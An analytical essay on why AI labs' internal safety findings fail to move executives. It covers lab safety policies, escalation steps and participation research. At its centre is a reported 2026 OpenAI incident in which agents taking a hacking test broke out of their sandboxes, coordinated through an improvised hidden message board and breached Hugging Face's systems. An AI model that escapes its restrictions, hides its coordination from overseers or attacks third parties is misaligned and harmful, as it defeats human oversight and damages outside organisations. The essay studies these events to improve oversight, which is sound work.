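# Why AI labs' internal safety findings fail to move executives who took no part in them, and how to make them bind

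## What a safety finding is, who decides on it and what it means for it to bind

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new model for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour before release, and monitor it during training and after release. Three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have each published a policy on how they judge the results and what they will do about them. A safety finding is the recorded outcome of a test, a red-team exercise, a monitoring alert or an incident review that bears on how dangerous a system is. In a red-team exercise, people attack or misuse a system to find its weaknesses before others do. A score on a hacking test is a finding, and so is a tester's concern that a model flatters people who are unwell, provided it was written down.

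A finding usually passes through several people before it reaches someone who can delay a release, and it can become less persuasive along the way.

### Who handles a finding

The first people involved are testers, who write the test questions, run them, and try by hand to make the model misbehave. Some work for the lab and some come from outside. In its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme in which companies describe their safety practices, OpenAI reported that it worked with more than 100 external red teamers before it launched GPT-4o. They came from 29 countries, spoke 45 languages, and had access to successive versions of the model for several months. Anyone who helped plan, run or observe this kind of work is a participant in the finding, including an executive who sat in for an afternoon but not one who only read the summary.

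On-call responders, who handle the alerts that monitoring tools raise, have to judge findings quickly, and their judgement can settle a matter before any executive hears of it. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI described an alert from June 27 about a port sweep, a systematic search for openings in a network, inside the company's research environment. The responders traced it to AI agents that were taking a test of hacking skill, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

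Safety reviewers collect the findings on a model, estimate how much danger remains once safeguards are in place, and recommend what to do. Executives then decide, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Here, a decision-maker is any person or body that can delay, change or stop the activity a finding concerns. Who counts as one therefore depends on the activity. An engineer who can halt a single test run is a decision-maker for that run but not for a product launch.

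Escalation means passing a finding to someone with more authority, and it doesn't have to start with a tester. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any OpenAI employee may now flag suspected misbehaviour by a model for the safety and alignment teams to review.

### What a lab knows before release

Labs seldom describe in detail what they look at before a launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank. The company published it after withdrawing a faulty update, and it describes the review process as it stood in early 2025.

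OpenAI's staff ran each candidate model through offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. The company treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. Separate safety evaluations checked whether the model met a minimum standard. These mostly tested how it responded to malicious users trying to do direct harm, though staff also tested its answers to questions about suicide and health. If a model might be among the most capable, staff also tested whether it could cause severe harm, such as by helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and red teams inside and outside the company attacked it.

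Experienced model designers also talked at length with each new model, in sessions known inside the company as "vibe checks". They judged whether the model seemed helpful and respectful and whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should act. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test on a small number of users, in which some got the new version and others kept the old one. It compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

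OpenAI described only the safety evaluations as blocking, meaning that a bad result could hold up the launch by itself. The company also tested for hallucination (the confident invention of facts) and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch. Hands-on impressions, offline scores and user ratings informed the decision but were not treated as blocking. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear.

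So in early 2025, whether a problem could stop a launch depended more on the type of harm than on its severity. A model could fail review for helping someone build a weapon, but there were no formal grounds for failing one that misled or flattered an ordinary user. In May 2025 OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, and to acting on qualitative signals even when the user trial looked good.

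Even a blocking test needs someone to interpret it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), written to satisfy Californian and European law, explains that the company's routine evaluations measure proxies. Staff set in advance a score that would suggest a model has reached a new tier of risk. A low score helps to rule the tier out, but a high one does not prove that the model has reached it, so staff then turn to expert red-teaming, consultations and more expensive outside evaluations. The company calls the conclusion "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so two honest reviewers could read the same results differently.

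### Advisory and binding findings

Any lab can apply OpenAI's distinction between evidence that blocks and evidence that informs to any of its findings. An advisory finding is one that decision-makers may set aside without giving reasons, so work continues until somebody persuades them to stop it. A finding is binding if work stops or changes by default until a named person overrules the finding, records why and takes responsibility for carrying on.

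The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is an example of an advisory finding. Some expert testers had said that the new model "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because users in the trial liked it.

OpenAI's finding about its Astra model was binding, or close to it. The company's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), sets two thresholds of dangerous capability. If a model reaches High, OpenAI does not deploy it until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after several days of evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It paused work on the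 model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On September 1, it confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model, in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The policy had established sixteen months earlier that a Critical rating mattered, so nobody had to win that argument again. The example is still imperfect, because OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged whether Astra had crossed it, and said within two weeks of the first announcement that it was rewriting the policy.

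### The formal route at each lab

Each lab's policy contains some version of decision rights, a written statement of who may stop, continue or restart an activity.

At OpenAI the central body is the Safety Advisory Group, which the *Preparedness Framework* describes as an internal, cross-functional group of company leaders. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reads two reports on a model, one of them about the safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. A spokesperson told the publication Obsolete, in *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, that the group's leadership rotates in one-year terms to combine continuity with fresh views.

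Two later documents add to this route. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it first adds measures that reduce the risk. Staff must also write down why they consider the risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. This is one of the more useful requirements in these policies because a later finding can then contradict specific written reasoning.

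The other document concerns training, which the older route reached only at the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, a second team member writes a dissent looking for holes in the argument. The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The board committee gets access to the file. OpenAI was still introducing these guidelines internally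 when it published them.

The OpenAI route may be out of date. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the company said in August 2026 that its *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Constantin also recounts a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

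Anthropic relies more on documents than on a standing committee. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since July 8, 2026, centres on two publications: a Frontier Safety Roadmap with detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models. Outside reviewers examine some of these reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect members of Anthropic's board, has had a formal role in this process since April 2026. The trust may request an external review of a Risk Report, must approve the choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings, according to Anthropic's (2026) log of policy changes.

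The policy used to be more mechanical. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the first version, from 2023, in which Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 the company completely rewrote the policy, and in April it added a clarification that it remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it. A duty to pause makes the finding that triggers it binding, but a freedom to pause leaves the finding advisory, since any company already has that freedom. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi saw little in the new roadmap likely to bind Anthropic in any important way, and thought that the arrangement rests on trust. But he thought the veto points, where the chief science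 officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can block a big advance in capabilities, were among the commitments that matter most.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, points at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. Under the February 2025 version, which Google has since revised, a model that reached an early-warning threshold needed a response plan, which corporate bodies such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed and approved. On paper that is a stronger role than the one OpenAI gives its advisory group, although approving a response plan is not the same as approving a launch. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists internal and external oversight among the elements that recur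 across companies' policies, along with commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before the protections are ready.

### When doing nothing is the right answer

A finding that changes nothing has not necessarily failed, because it may be wrong. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy, in October 2024, it found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Leaving these out makes a model look safer than it is. Evaluations can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, since a high score on a proxy can overstate what the model could do in the world. By February 2026, Anthropic was reporting that it was increasingly hard to rule out with confidence that a model had reached one of its thresholds, on the automation of AI research, and that doing so required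 assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Other findings are correct but minor. Fried and Sabin describe one of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which a model uploaded a task image to a public file-hosting site to get search results, without asking the user. That calls for a fix and probably a wider look at what else the model uploads, but it would be a poor reason to cancel a release.

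The hardest cases for outsiders to judge are those where executives accept a finding but decide that something else outweighs it. Safety measures can be expensive. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable training runs adds roughly 20% to the computing they need, and an executive who rejected that increase because the danger seemed remote might have been making a defensible choice. But the estimate of the danger can be badly wrong. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. It made the monitoring compulsory after the break-in.

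It is therefore fairer to judge a lab's handling of a finding by whether someone with the authority to act understood it and gave a reason for going ahead that others could later check. Counting how many findings led to a delay can't measure how well the lab handled them.

### Why a sound finding might still change nothing

When work goes ahead despite a correct and serious safety finding, one explanation is that the decision-makers were absent from the testing. Participants gain tacit knowledge, which they cannot fully put into words, so no report carries all of it. If this is the main reason, we would expect executives who have watched a test to act on findings that equally capable colleagues set aside after only reading about the test.

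Or the finding was conveyed vaguely, late, or to someone who could not act on it. In that case, attendance matters much less, and a clearer account sent to the right person should move an executive who did not attend.

The rival explanation is that the executives understood the finding and had reasons to go ahead. Perhaps a competitor was about to launch, revenue depended on the date, or they thought the testers were too cautious. Such an executive could repeat the finding accurately and still defend the decision. Attending the test or reading a better memo would not have changed that decision, so the remaining remedies are rules agreed in advance, a veto held by someone else, and a requirement to record the reasons for going ahead. Both explanations can also be true at once, since an executive with a strong motive to launch has little reason to press a tester on what a vague warning meant.

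## Finding the point at which a warning was lost: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

When a lab goes ahead despite a serious finding, outsiders cannot tell from the decision alone whether the executives understood the finding or never received it. Anyone reviewing the case has to work out how far the finding got.

### Six steps from a test result to a remedy

Somebody has to record a finding and pass it to a person who can act. That person has to understand it, believe it and act on it, and the remedy has to work. Each step raises a question that a particular kind of evidence would answer.

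| Step | Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Did someone write down what they saw at the time? | A dated ticket, log entry, message or test report |
| Passed up | Did it reach someone able to delay, change or stop the activity? | A message to that person, or minutes of a meeting they attended |
| Understood | Did that person grasp what it meant for the decision in front of them? | Their own restatement of it in a reply or decision note |
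| Believed | Did they think it true, and serious enough to matter? | Their estimate of the danger, or the questions they put to the testers |
| Acted on | Did they change anything? | An order, a new safeguard or a written refusal |
| Fixed | Did the remedy hold when someone tried to defeat it? | A retest by someone other than its owner |

The middle steps are easy to confuse. An executive can understand what the testers are worried about and still think they are wrong, which is a failure of belief. Another might agree with the testers and launch anyway because a delay would cost too much. The two cases look alike from outside, and few people put their disbelief in writing. It helps to ask afterwards whether the executive would have kept the launch date even if they had been certain that the testers were right. Better evidence might have changed the decision only if the answer is no.

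Small losses at each step add up quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has 100 findings that all deserve a remedy, and that each of six steps succeeds 80% of the time. Staff record 80 of the findings, and 64 reach a decision-maker, who understands 51, believes 41 and acts on 33. Only 26 end in a fix that works, even though nobody is doing a terrible job at any step. Making a single step perfect would raise that number to 33. To fix 80, the lab would need every step to succeed about 96% of the time.

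When one step is much worse than the rest, improving that step helps most. If five steps each succeed 95% of the time and the sixth only 20%, about 15 findings in 100 end in a working fix. Perfecting the five good steps would raise that to 20, while raising the bad one to 80% would bring it to 62. A lab whose real trouble is executives who refuse to delay would therefore gain little from clearer reports.

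Multiplying the percentages is valid only if each one is measured among the findings that passed the earlier steps. The calculation also treats all findings alike, although a dramatic finding will pass most steps easily and an ambiguous one may be hard to get through several. Some findings can skip steps, as when an on-call engineer has the power to halt a test run or a binding rule halts it by default.

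### What OpenAI's staff saw before the break-in

The Hugging Face incident is a good case for this kind of diagnosis because OpenAI published a dated account of it. In the spring of 2026, the company was training and testing AI agents in sandboxes, which are computing environments that restrict what a model can reach. Many of these agents should have had no internet access and no contact with one another. In May, they began leaving notes for each other in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI calls this a message board and dates the first post to May 12, when an agent asked for a file that it needed for its task but could not get.

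Around May 26, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom it told in either of its accounts of the incident. People saw the problem more than six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but we don't know whether they wrote it down.

The port-sweep alert of June 27 left a clearer trail. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a hacking test that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI, they also established that the agents were using the software service as an improvised message board and a stepping stone into the network. The on-call staff still let the run continue.

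The responders may have reached that view because they knew the agents were taking a hacking test, which would be an innocent explanation for a port sweep. But the test does not explain the message board. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, and agents that share what they learn are more capable than the ones the company thought it was testing. The responders also may not have known how much had already gone wrong. OpenAI's later investigation found that agents had gained administrator control of the service on June 26, the day before the alert, and used it until July 4.

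Late on July 4 the agents' activity overloaded the service and it stopped working. An alert on July 5 brought in responders, who this time found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that someone had taken control. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials that day, and over July 5 and 6 they blocked the route they knew about and rebuilt the service. OpenAI also reported the flaw to the software's maker. The hacking tests resumed on July 7.

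OpenAI thought it had dealt with the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), a report on the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The rebuild had also wiped the message board, but OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that this was only a side effect. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on July 8 (UTC), less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, and had a new message board running that afternoon.

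The repair had closed one way out but had not removed the agents' reasons for looking for one. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198. When the tests restarted, agents again faced tasks that they could not complete honestly.

Between July 11 and July 13, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on July 16 but did not know who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

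At 12:03 UTC on July 19, another alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate unusual activity inside the company's own network. By 17:37 responders had begun stopping the ExploitGym runs. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its own break-in. OpenAI's staff had traced the break-in to the agents because the agents were also attacking OpenAI, and the company disclosed its involvement on July 21.

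### Where the warning stopped

In a summary of the technical report, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Missing a sign and failing to act on it are different faults, and we can partly separate them using the dates.

The late-May observation was lost at one of the first two steps. Either the team kept no proper record, or the record did not reach anyone who treated it as their problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes the observation as something OpenAI knew in late May. That is a natural way to write about a company, but it hides the fact that a team knew while the people who decided on July 7 to restart the tests apparently did not.

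On June 27 there was an alert, an investigation and a decision, so the failure came later in the sequence. The responders had the essential facts but misjudged what they meant. They may also have failed to pass those facts on, since OpenAI wrote that on July 5 and 6 the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Either nobody had told these leaders about the board in a form they noticed, or they knew about it but did not understand why it mattered. OpenAI does not separate the two, but its mention of the board's existence makes the first more likely.

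A lack of power to stop the test seems a less likely cause. On July 19, responders began shutting down the same test within six hours of an alert, so somebody at or near their level could stop it once they thought it necessary. However, the technical report does not identify who authorised the shutdown, and OpenAI's plan to clarify who may pause or restart a run suggests that this was not always clear.

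The response to the July 5 outage shows how a failure at one step can cause another later. OpenAI acted within hours, but its responders understood the problem as agents having broken into a piece of internal software. Patching and rebuilding was a sensible remedy for a software flaw, but a poor one for agents that kept looking for ways round their restrictions and shared what they found. Some staff had seen evidence of this in May and June. Even after the break-in, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first understood the episode mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models adopting misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

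The leaders in OpenAI's sentence may not be its top executives. The company did not name them, and its shorter account narrowed the description to the leaders responsible for the July 5 incident, who could be the heads of a response team. A chief information security officer would normally be among such people or just above them, but neither account shows what OpenAI's chief executive or president knew. The incident therefore does not prove that the company's top executives received a finding and failed to grasp it.

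OpenAI's two accounts, both published on August 26, 2026, also differ over how much blame the company accepts. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the shorter account it wrote that they "should have", and added that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident. With "should have", OpenAI concedes that the on-call staff, or the system they worked in, fell short of a standard. "Could have" means only that the information was there, so the staff may still have made a reasonable decision that turned out badly. The difference may exist only because different people drafted the two accounts, but a reader who saw only the longer, more formal technical report would come away with a kinder view of the company. Neither wording commits OpenAI to the claim in The Next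 Web's headline that earlier signals could have prevented the breach, since an earlier response might have failed too, as the one on July 5 did.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring, which covers agents' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been useful, but the June 27 alert came two weeks before the break-in, and the late-May observation more than a month before it. Another alert helps only if the person who receives it recognises what it means, or has instructions to stop the run without having to decide whether to.

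### A warning that arrived and was refused

The New York Times reported a different failure on September 29, 2026. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of the article, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the break-in because they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, either to gauge how advanced they were or to keep them secure. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. Times reporters saw the messages. The employees said that the company introduced no further security measures.

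In these emails, the employees objected to a lack of monitoring that would have produced findings. The emails did not report the result of a test, so they were not findings in the strict sense. But the warning got much further than the one about the message board. The employees sent it in writing to people at the top of the company, who read it closely enough to reply. The headline's word "ignored" is slightly misleading, because the executives considered the request and turned it down.

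It is harder to tell whether they believed the warning. They cited the schedule, which has no bearing on whether the employees were right. That suggests they accepted the point, or at least did not think it worth disputing, and put the release date first. But the Times paraphrased the reply, and a fuller version might show that an executive thought the existing monitoring was good enough. It is also unclear what evidence the employees offered, which matters because a general worry about monitoring is easier to dismiss than a log showing agents on the internet.

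OpenAI responded to the article in general terms. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), an account of the Times article for the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He also said that OpenAI needed to improve faster and had slowed some of its development. None of this contradicts the employees' story, because a company can have working channels and take a concern seriously and still say no. In this case the channel worked, since the emails reached the executives they were meant for.

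Employees also said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many of the day-to-day security decisions, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, is not deeply involved, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), another Chinese account of the article. If so, a warning sent to Altman might not have gone to the person making the decision. We don't know which executives received the two emails.

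It is plausible that the executives' refusal caused the break-in, but no published evidence establishes this. The emails seem to describe the relevant gap, since OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning did not cover the tests in which the break-in happened, but the article does not tie the emails to those tests. OpenAI has also said that the research model behind most of the break-in was never intended for release, so pressure to meet a release date does not easily explain how staff tested it. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a commercial product, and pressure to release it could have affected how the company ran the whole test programme.

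The two cases need different remedies. The people who saw the message board needed a rule about what they had to report and to whom, and someone whose job was to compare a strange observation in May with a strange alert in June. An executive told plainly about the message board on July 6 might well have kept the tests switched off. Clearer writing is unlikely to have helped the two employees, because their executives already had the message and gave a reason for rejecting it. Changing that outcome would have required a limit that the executives could not waive to save time, or someone else with the power to insist on the monitoring.

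Executives' priorities may still influence on-call staff without a direct order, because staff learn from what happens to colleagues who ask for a delay. If word gets round that executives put the release date first, a responder looking at an ambiguous alert on a Saturday, as June 27 was, has one more reason to let the run continue. The Times's sources described a wider pattern in which OpenAI did not prioritise security. They included outside researchers who said the company at first disregarded their reports of flaws in its systems, although OpenAI says it acts promptly on such reports. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, told the newspaper that OpenAI's security was what one would expect of a lab that had grown so fast and cared more about beating competitors than protecting its infrastructure.

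If that is right, some findings that appear to get lost among junior staff are in fact lost because of decisions made at the top, and better escalation rules alone will not be enough. The evidence from the incident is mixed. No source shows that the June 27 responders felt pressure over dates. The July 5 responders took a service offline the day they found it compromised, which suggests they were not afraid to interrupt the work. But the tests were running again two days later.

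### How much the evidence can support

Almost everything known about who saw what inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI. The company did bring in three outside researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is valuable, but it covers what the agents did and why. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

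OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, which excluded the late-May observation and the discovery on July 19. The June 27 alert fell within those dates, but almost all the records the investigators read were from July 7 or later. Their remit did not cover the company's own investigation or its planned remedies. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out and did not check its claims. No outsider has therefore confirmed the company's account of what its leaders did and did not know.

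Wijk and colleagues took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, except for the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators said they had noted every removal that mattered to their conclusions. They also said that they did not want to discourage labs from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

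Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, criticised how the investigation was set up more than the people who carried it out. Their main objection was that the company that built the model chose its own investigators and decided what they could see. They also pointed out that the investigators got the fuller data only late in their work and never had access to the unreleased model that powered 95% of the agents. There was far too much material for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI to analyse it, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The choice of scope matters most for tracing a lost warning, because an inquiry that covers the agents but not the staff can't show where the warning stopped, however good the investigators are.

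OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how its staff had responded to the early signs. A useful review would publish what the late-May team wrote and to whom, and the reason the on-call staff recorded on June 27 for letting the run continue. Those two records would resolve most of the uncertainty about the first three steps.

Neither OpenAI's accounts nor the Times's article compares an executive who watched the agents with one who only read about them, so they can't settle whether taking part in the testing changes an executive's mind. The incident suggests that first-hand experience may not be enough. The responders of June 27 investigated the alert themselves and found the message board, but still advised that the test could go on.

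## Deciding whether executives should take part in the testing

Seeing a danger firsthand did not lead OpenAI's on-call staff to stop the test, but it may still make a good response more likely. A lab that wants its executives to take findings more seriously could therefore invite them to take part in the testing. Psychologists and management researchers have studied this kind of remedy since the 1940s, though mostly on factory workers and students.

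The studies measured several different effects. Taking part may make people like a piece of work, or feel committed to it, without changing what they do. Only a change in what executives do will delay a launch. An executive can enjoy a red-team session, praise the team and still launch on the original date.

### Factory workers with a say in their own jobs

The best-known experiment took place in 1947 at the Harwood pyjama factory in Marion, Virginia. Lester Coch, the personnel manager, and John French, a psychologist, wanted to know why workers resisted changes to their jobs. They published their results as *Overcoming Resistance to Change* (1948). Most accounts leave out the workers' union, but *Democracy and worker representation in the management of change* (Desmond and Wilson, 2018) includes it.

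Managers changed the jobs and piece rates of four groups of workers. They called 18 pressers into an office, told them competition made the change necessary, and took questions. Thirteen pyjama folders chose representatives, who helped design the new job and set the new production rates. In two smaller groups, of eight and seven, everyone took part in those decisions.

The pressers turned hostile, held back output and filed grievances, and three of the 18 left within 40 days. Their output fell to about two-thirds of its old level and stayed there for 30 days, according to Learn2Reinvent's blog post *What One Pajama Factory Story Can Teach Us About Resistance to Change* (2019). Coch and French reported that output in the groups where everyone took part soon recovered and then rose to about 14% above its old level.

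Managers broke up the pressers' group after 32 days. About two and a half months later, Coch and French brought 13 of the pressers back together for a new job of similar difficulty and let all of them take part in planning it. The group quickly reached the target. This is the most persuasive part of the experiment because the same people behaved differently, although the angriest pressers may have been among the five who were missing.

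So taking part seems to have changed behaviour as well as mood, but it's hard to say why. Pressers and folders did different work, and the pressers already had a reputation for limiting one another's output. The researchers also showed the participating groups why costs had to fall, using two garments, one sold in 1946 and the other in 1947 for half the price, while the pressers got a drier explanation. That demonstration may account for part of the difference, and a lab could give its executives a similarly vivid one without letting them shape the test.

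The demonstration may also have misled the workers. Desmond and Wilson point out that US consumer prices rose by 17% between June 1946 and March 1947, so a garment that halved in price was not typical. Taking part can commit people to a conclusion that rests on poor evidence. If a lab wins an executive's support this way, that support is no further reason to think its finding is correct.

Harwood's workers also had a narrower choice than an executive has. *Participation and Social Engineering in Early Organizational Action Research* (Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen, 2017) examined the factory's earlier experiments and concluded that workers helped decide how to raise efficiency only after managers and researchers had decided to raise it. An executive can decide whether to launch at all. Helping to design a safety test may lead an executive to accept its method, but the executive could still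 refuse to delay the launch when the result warrants it.

French tried again with Joachim Israel and Dagfinn Ås in a Norwegian shoe factory (*An Experiment on Participation in a Norwegian Factory*, 1960). The groups with more say in decisions produced no more than the others. Their attitudes improved somewhat, mainly among workers who thought it right for them to have that much influence. The researchers suspected that the decisions had too little to do with output. Similarly, an executive who chooses the colour scheme of a risk dashboard is making a decision that has little to do with the risks.

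Later research on participation at work gives modest support at best. Eleven reviews, though they seem to disagree, point to statistically reliable effects on performance and satisfaction, but the average effects are so small that they may not matter in practice. *Effects of Participation in Decision Making on Performance and Employee Attitudes* (2007) is a meta-analysis of 36 studies of quality circles, in which employees meet to solve problems in their own work. It reports a moderate effect on job performance and a small effect on attitudes.

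### Students who built boxes and adjusted forecasts

Laboratory experiments isolate the effect of taking part better than factory studies can, but the stakes are trivial. In *The IKEA effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011) gave 52 people at a US university a plain storage box, either ready-made or to assemble themselves. On average, those who built the box bid 78 cents to keep it and rated their liking for it 3.8 out of 7, compared with 48 cents and 2.5 among those who got it ready-made.

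In another of their experiments, people folded origami frogs and cranes and bid 23 cents for their own work. Strangers bid 5 cents for the same origami and 27 cents for origami made by experts. Another 14 students guessed that others would bid about as much for their cranes as they had bid themselves, so the makers seem to have believed in the value of their work.

A red teamer who has spent a week building an attack may overrate it and be surprised when an executive isn't as alarmed. Some of the difference in alarm between testers and executives could therefore come from the testers. Having the executive help build the attack would close that gap, but their agreement wouldn't be evidence of how dangerous the model is.

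The extra value also depends on finishing the job. People who built a small Lego set bid twice as much for it as for their partner's set, but those who built one and took it apart showed no reliable preference for their own. In another experiment, with 39 people, those who finished assembling a box bid $1.46 for it, while those who stopped two steps short bid 59 cents. An executive who leaves before the result comes in, or who suggests a test that nobody runs, will probably gain little attachment to the work.

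Research on forecasting is closer to the executive's problem because it concerns accepting someone else's judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, paid 288 people, mostly in their twenties, to predict how high-school pupils had ranked on a maths test. They could use a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it. The share was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, and 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts.

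How far people could adjust the model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose to use it. In a larger online experiment, 47% chose the model when they could change nothing, 68% when they could move each forecast by 2 points, and 71% when they could move it by 5 or by 10. The share who accepted another person's forecasts nearly doubled, from 21% when they could change nothing to 41% when they could adjust the forecasts by up to 5 points, but most people still preferred their own guesses.

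These participants' choice determined their pay, so it showed more than a stated preference. But they gave up nothing by accepting a forecast, whereas a lab that accepts a safety finding may lose a month of sales. None of them was a professional forecaster, and the researchers said that studies of professionals would be especially informative. The most useful result for a lab is that a small but real influence may increase acceptance about as much as a large one. An executive could add a few scenarios to a test without controlling how staff score it.

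### Whether people use evaluations that they helped with

Governments and charities regularly pay for evaluations of their programmes and then ignore them. *Current Empirical Research on Evaluation Utilization* (Cousins and Leithwood, 1986) reviewed 65 studies of this problem in education, mental health and social services, and listed 12 factors that affect whether anyone uses the results. Six concerned how the evaluators did their work, and six concerned the setting in which people made the decision or policy.

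In *Research on evaluation use* (2009), Johnson, Greenseid and colleagues applied the same framework to 41 studies conducted between 1986 and 2005. They had to add a category for stakeholder involvement, meaning how people with an interest in an evaluation take part in it. They concluded that engagement and communication between evaluators and their clients are critical to meaningful use of evaluations.

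Research on stakeholder participation in programme evaluation is the most relevant for a lab because evaluation clients can often change the programme under study, but it is hard to interpret. Brandon and Fukunaga, in *Methods Used in Empirical Studies of Stakeholder Involvement in Program Evaluation*, screened 7,580 publications and found 43 articles worth examining closely. Daigneault, in *Taking stock of four decades of quantitative research on stakeholder participation*, noted that only a minority of the studies on participation and the use of evaluations are quantitative. Any link between the two may also arise because managers who already intend to use an evaluation have more reason to take part in it.

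*Process Use as a Usefulism* distinguishes the use of an evaluation's findings from "process use", the changes in people's attitudes, thinking and behaviour that come from taking part. An executive who watches a red team and afterwards asks better questions about monitoring has learned from the process. A lab could see plenty of such learning and still launch everything on schedule.

The factory and laboratory experiments all used workers, students or paid volunteers. The evaluation research includes people with some authority, but not necessarily anyone at the top of an organisation. Evidence of what happens when very senior people take part in an exercise that goes badly has to come from elsewhere.

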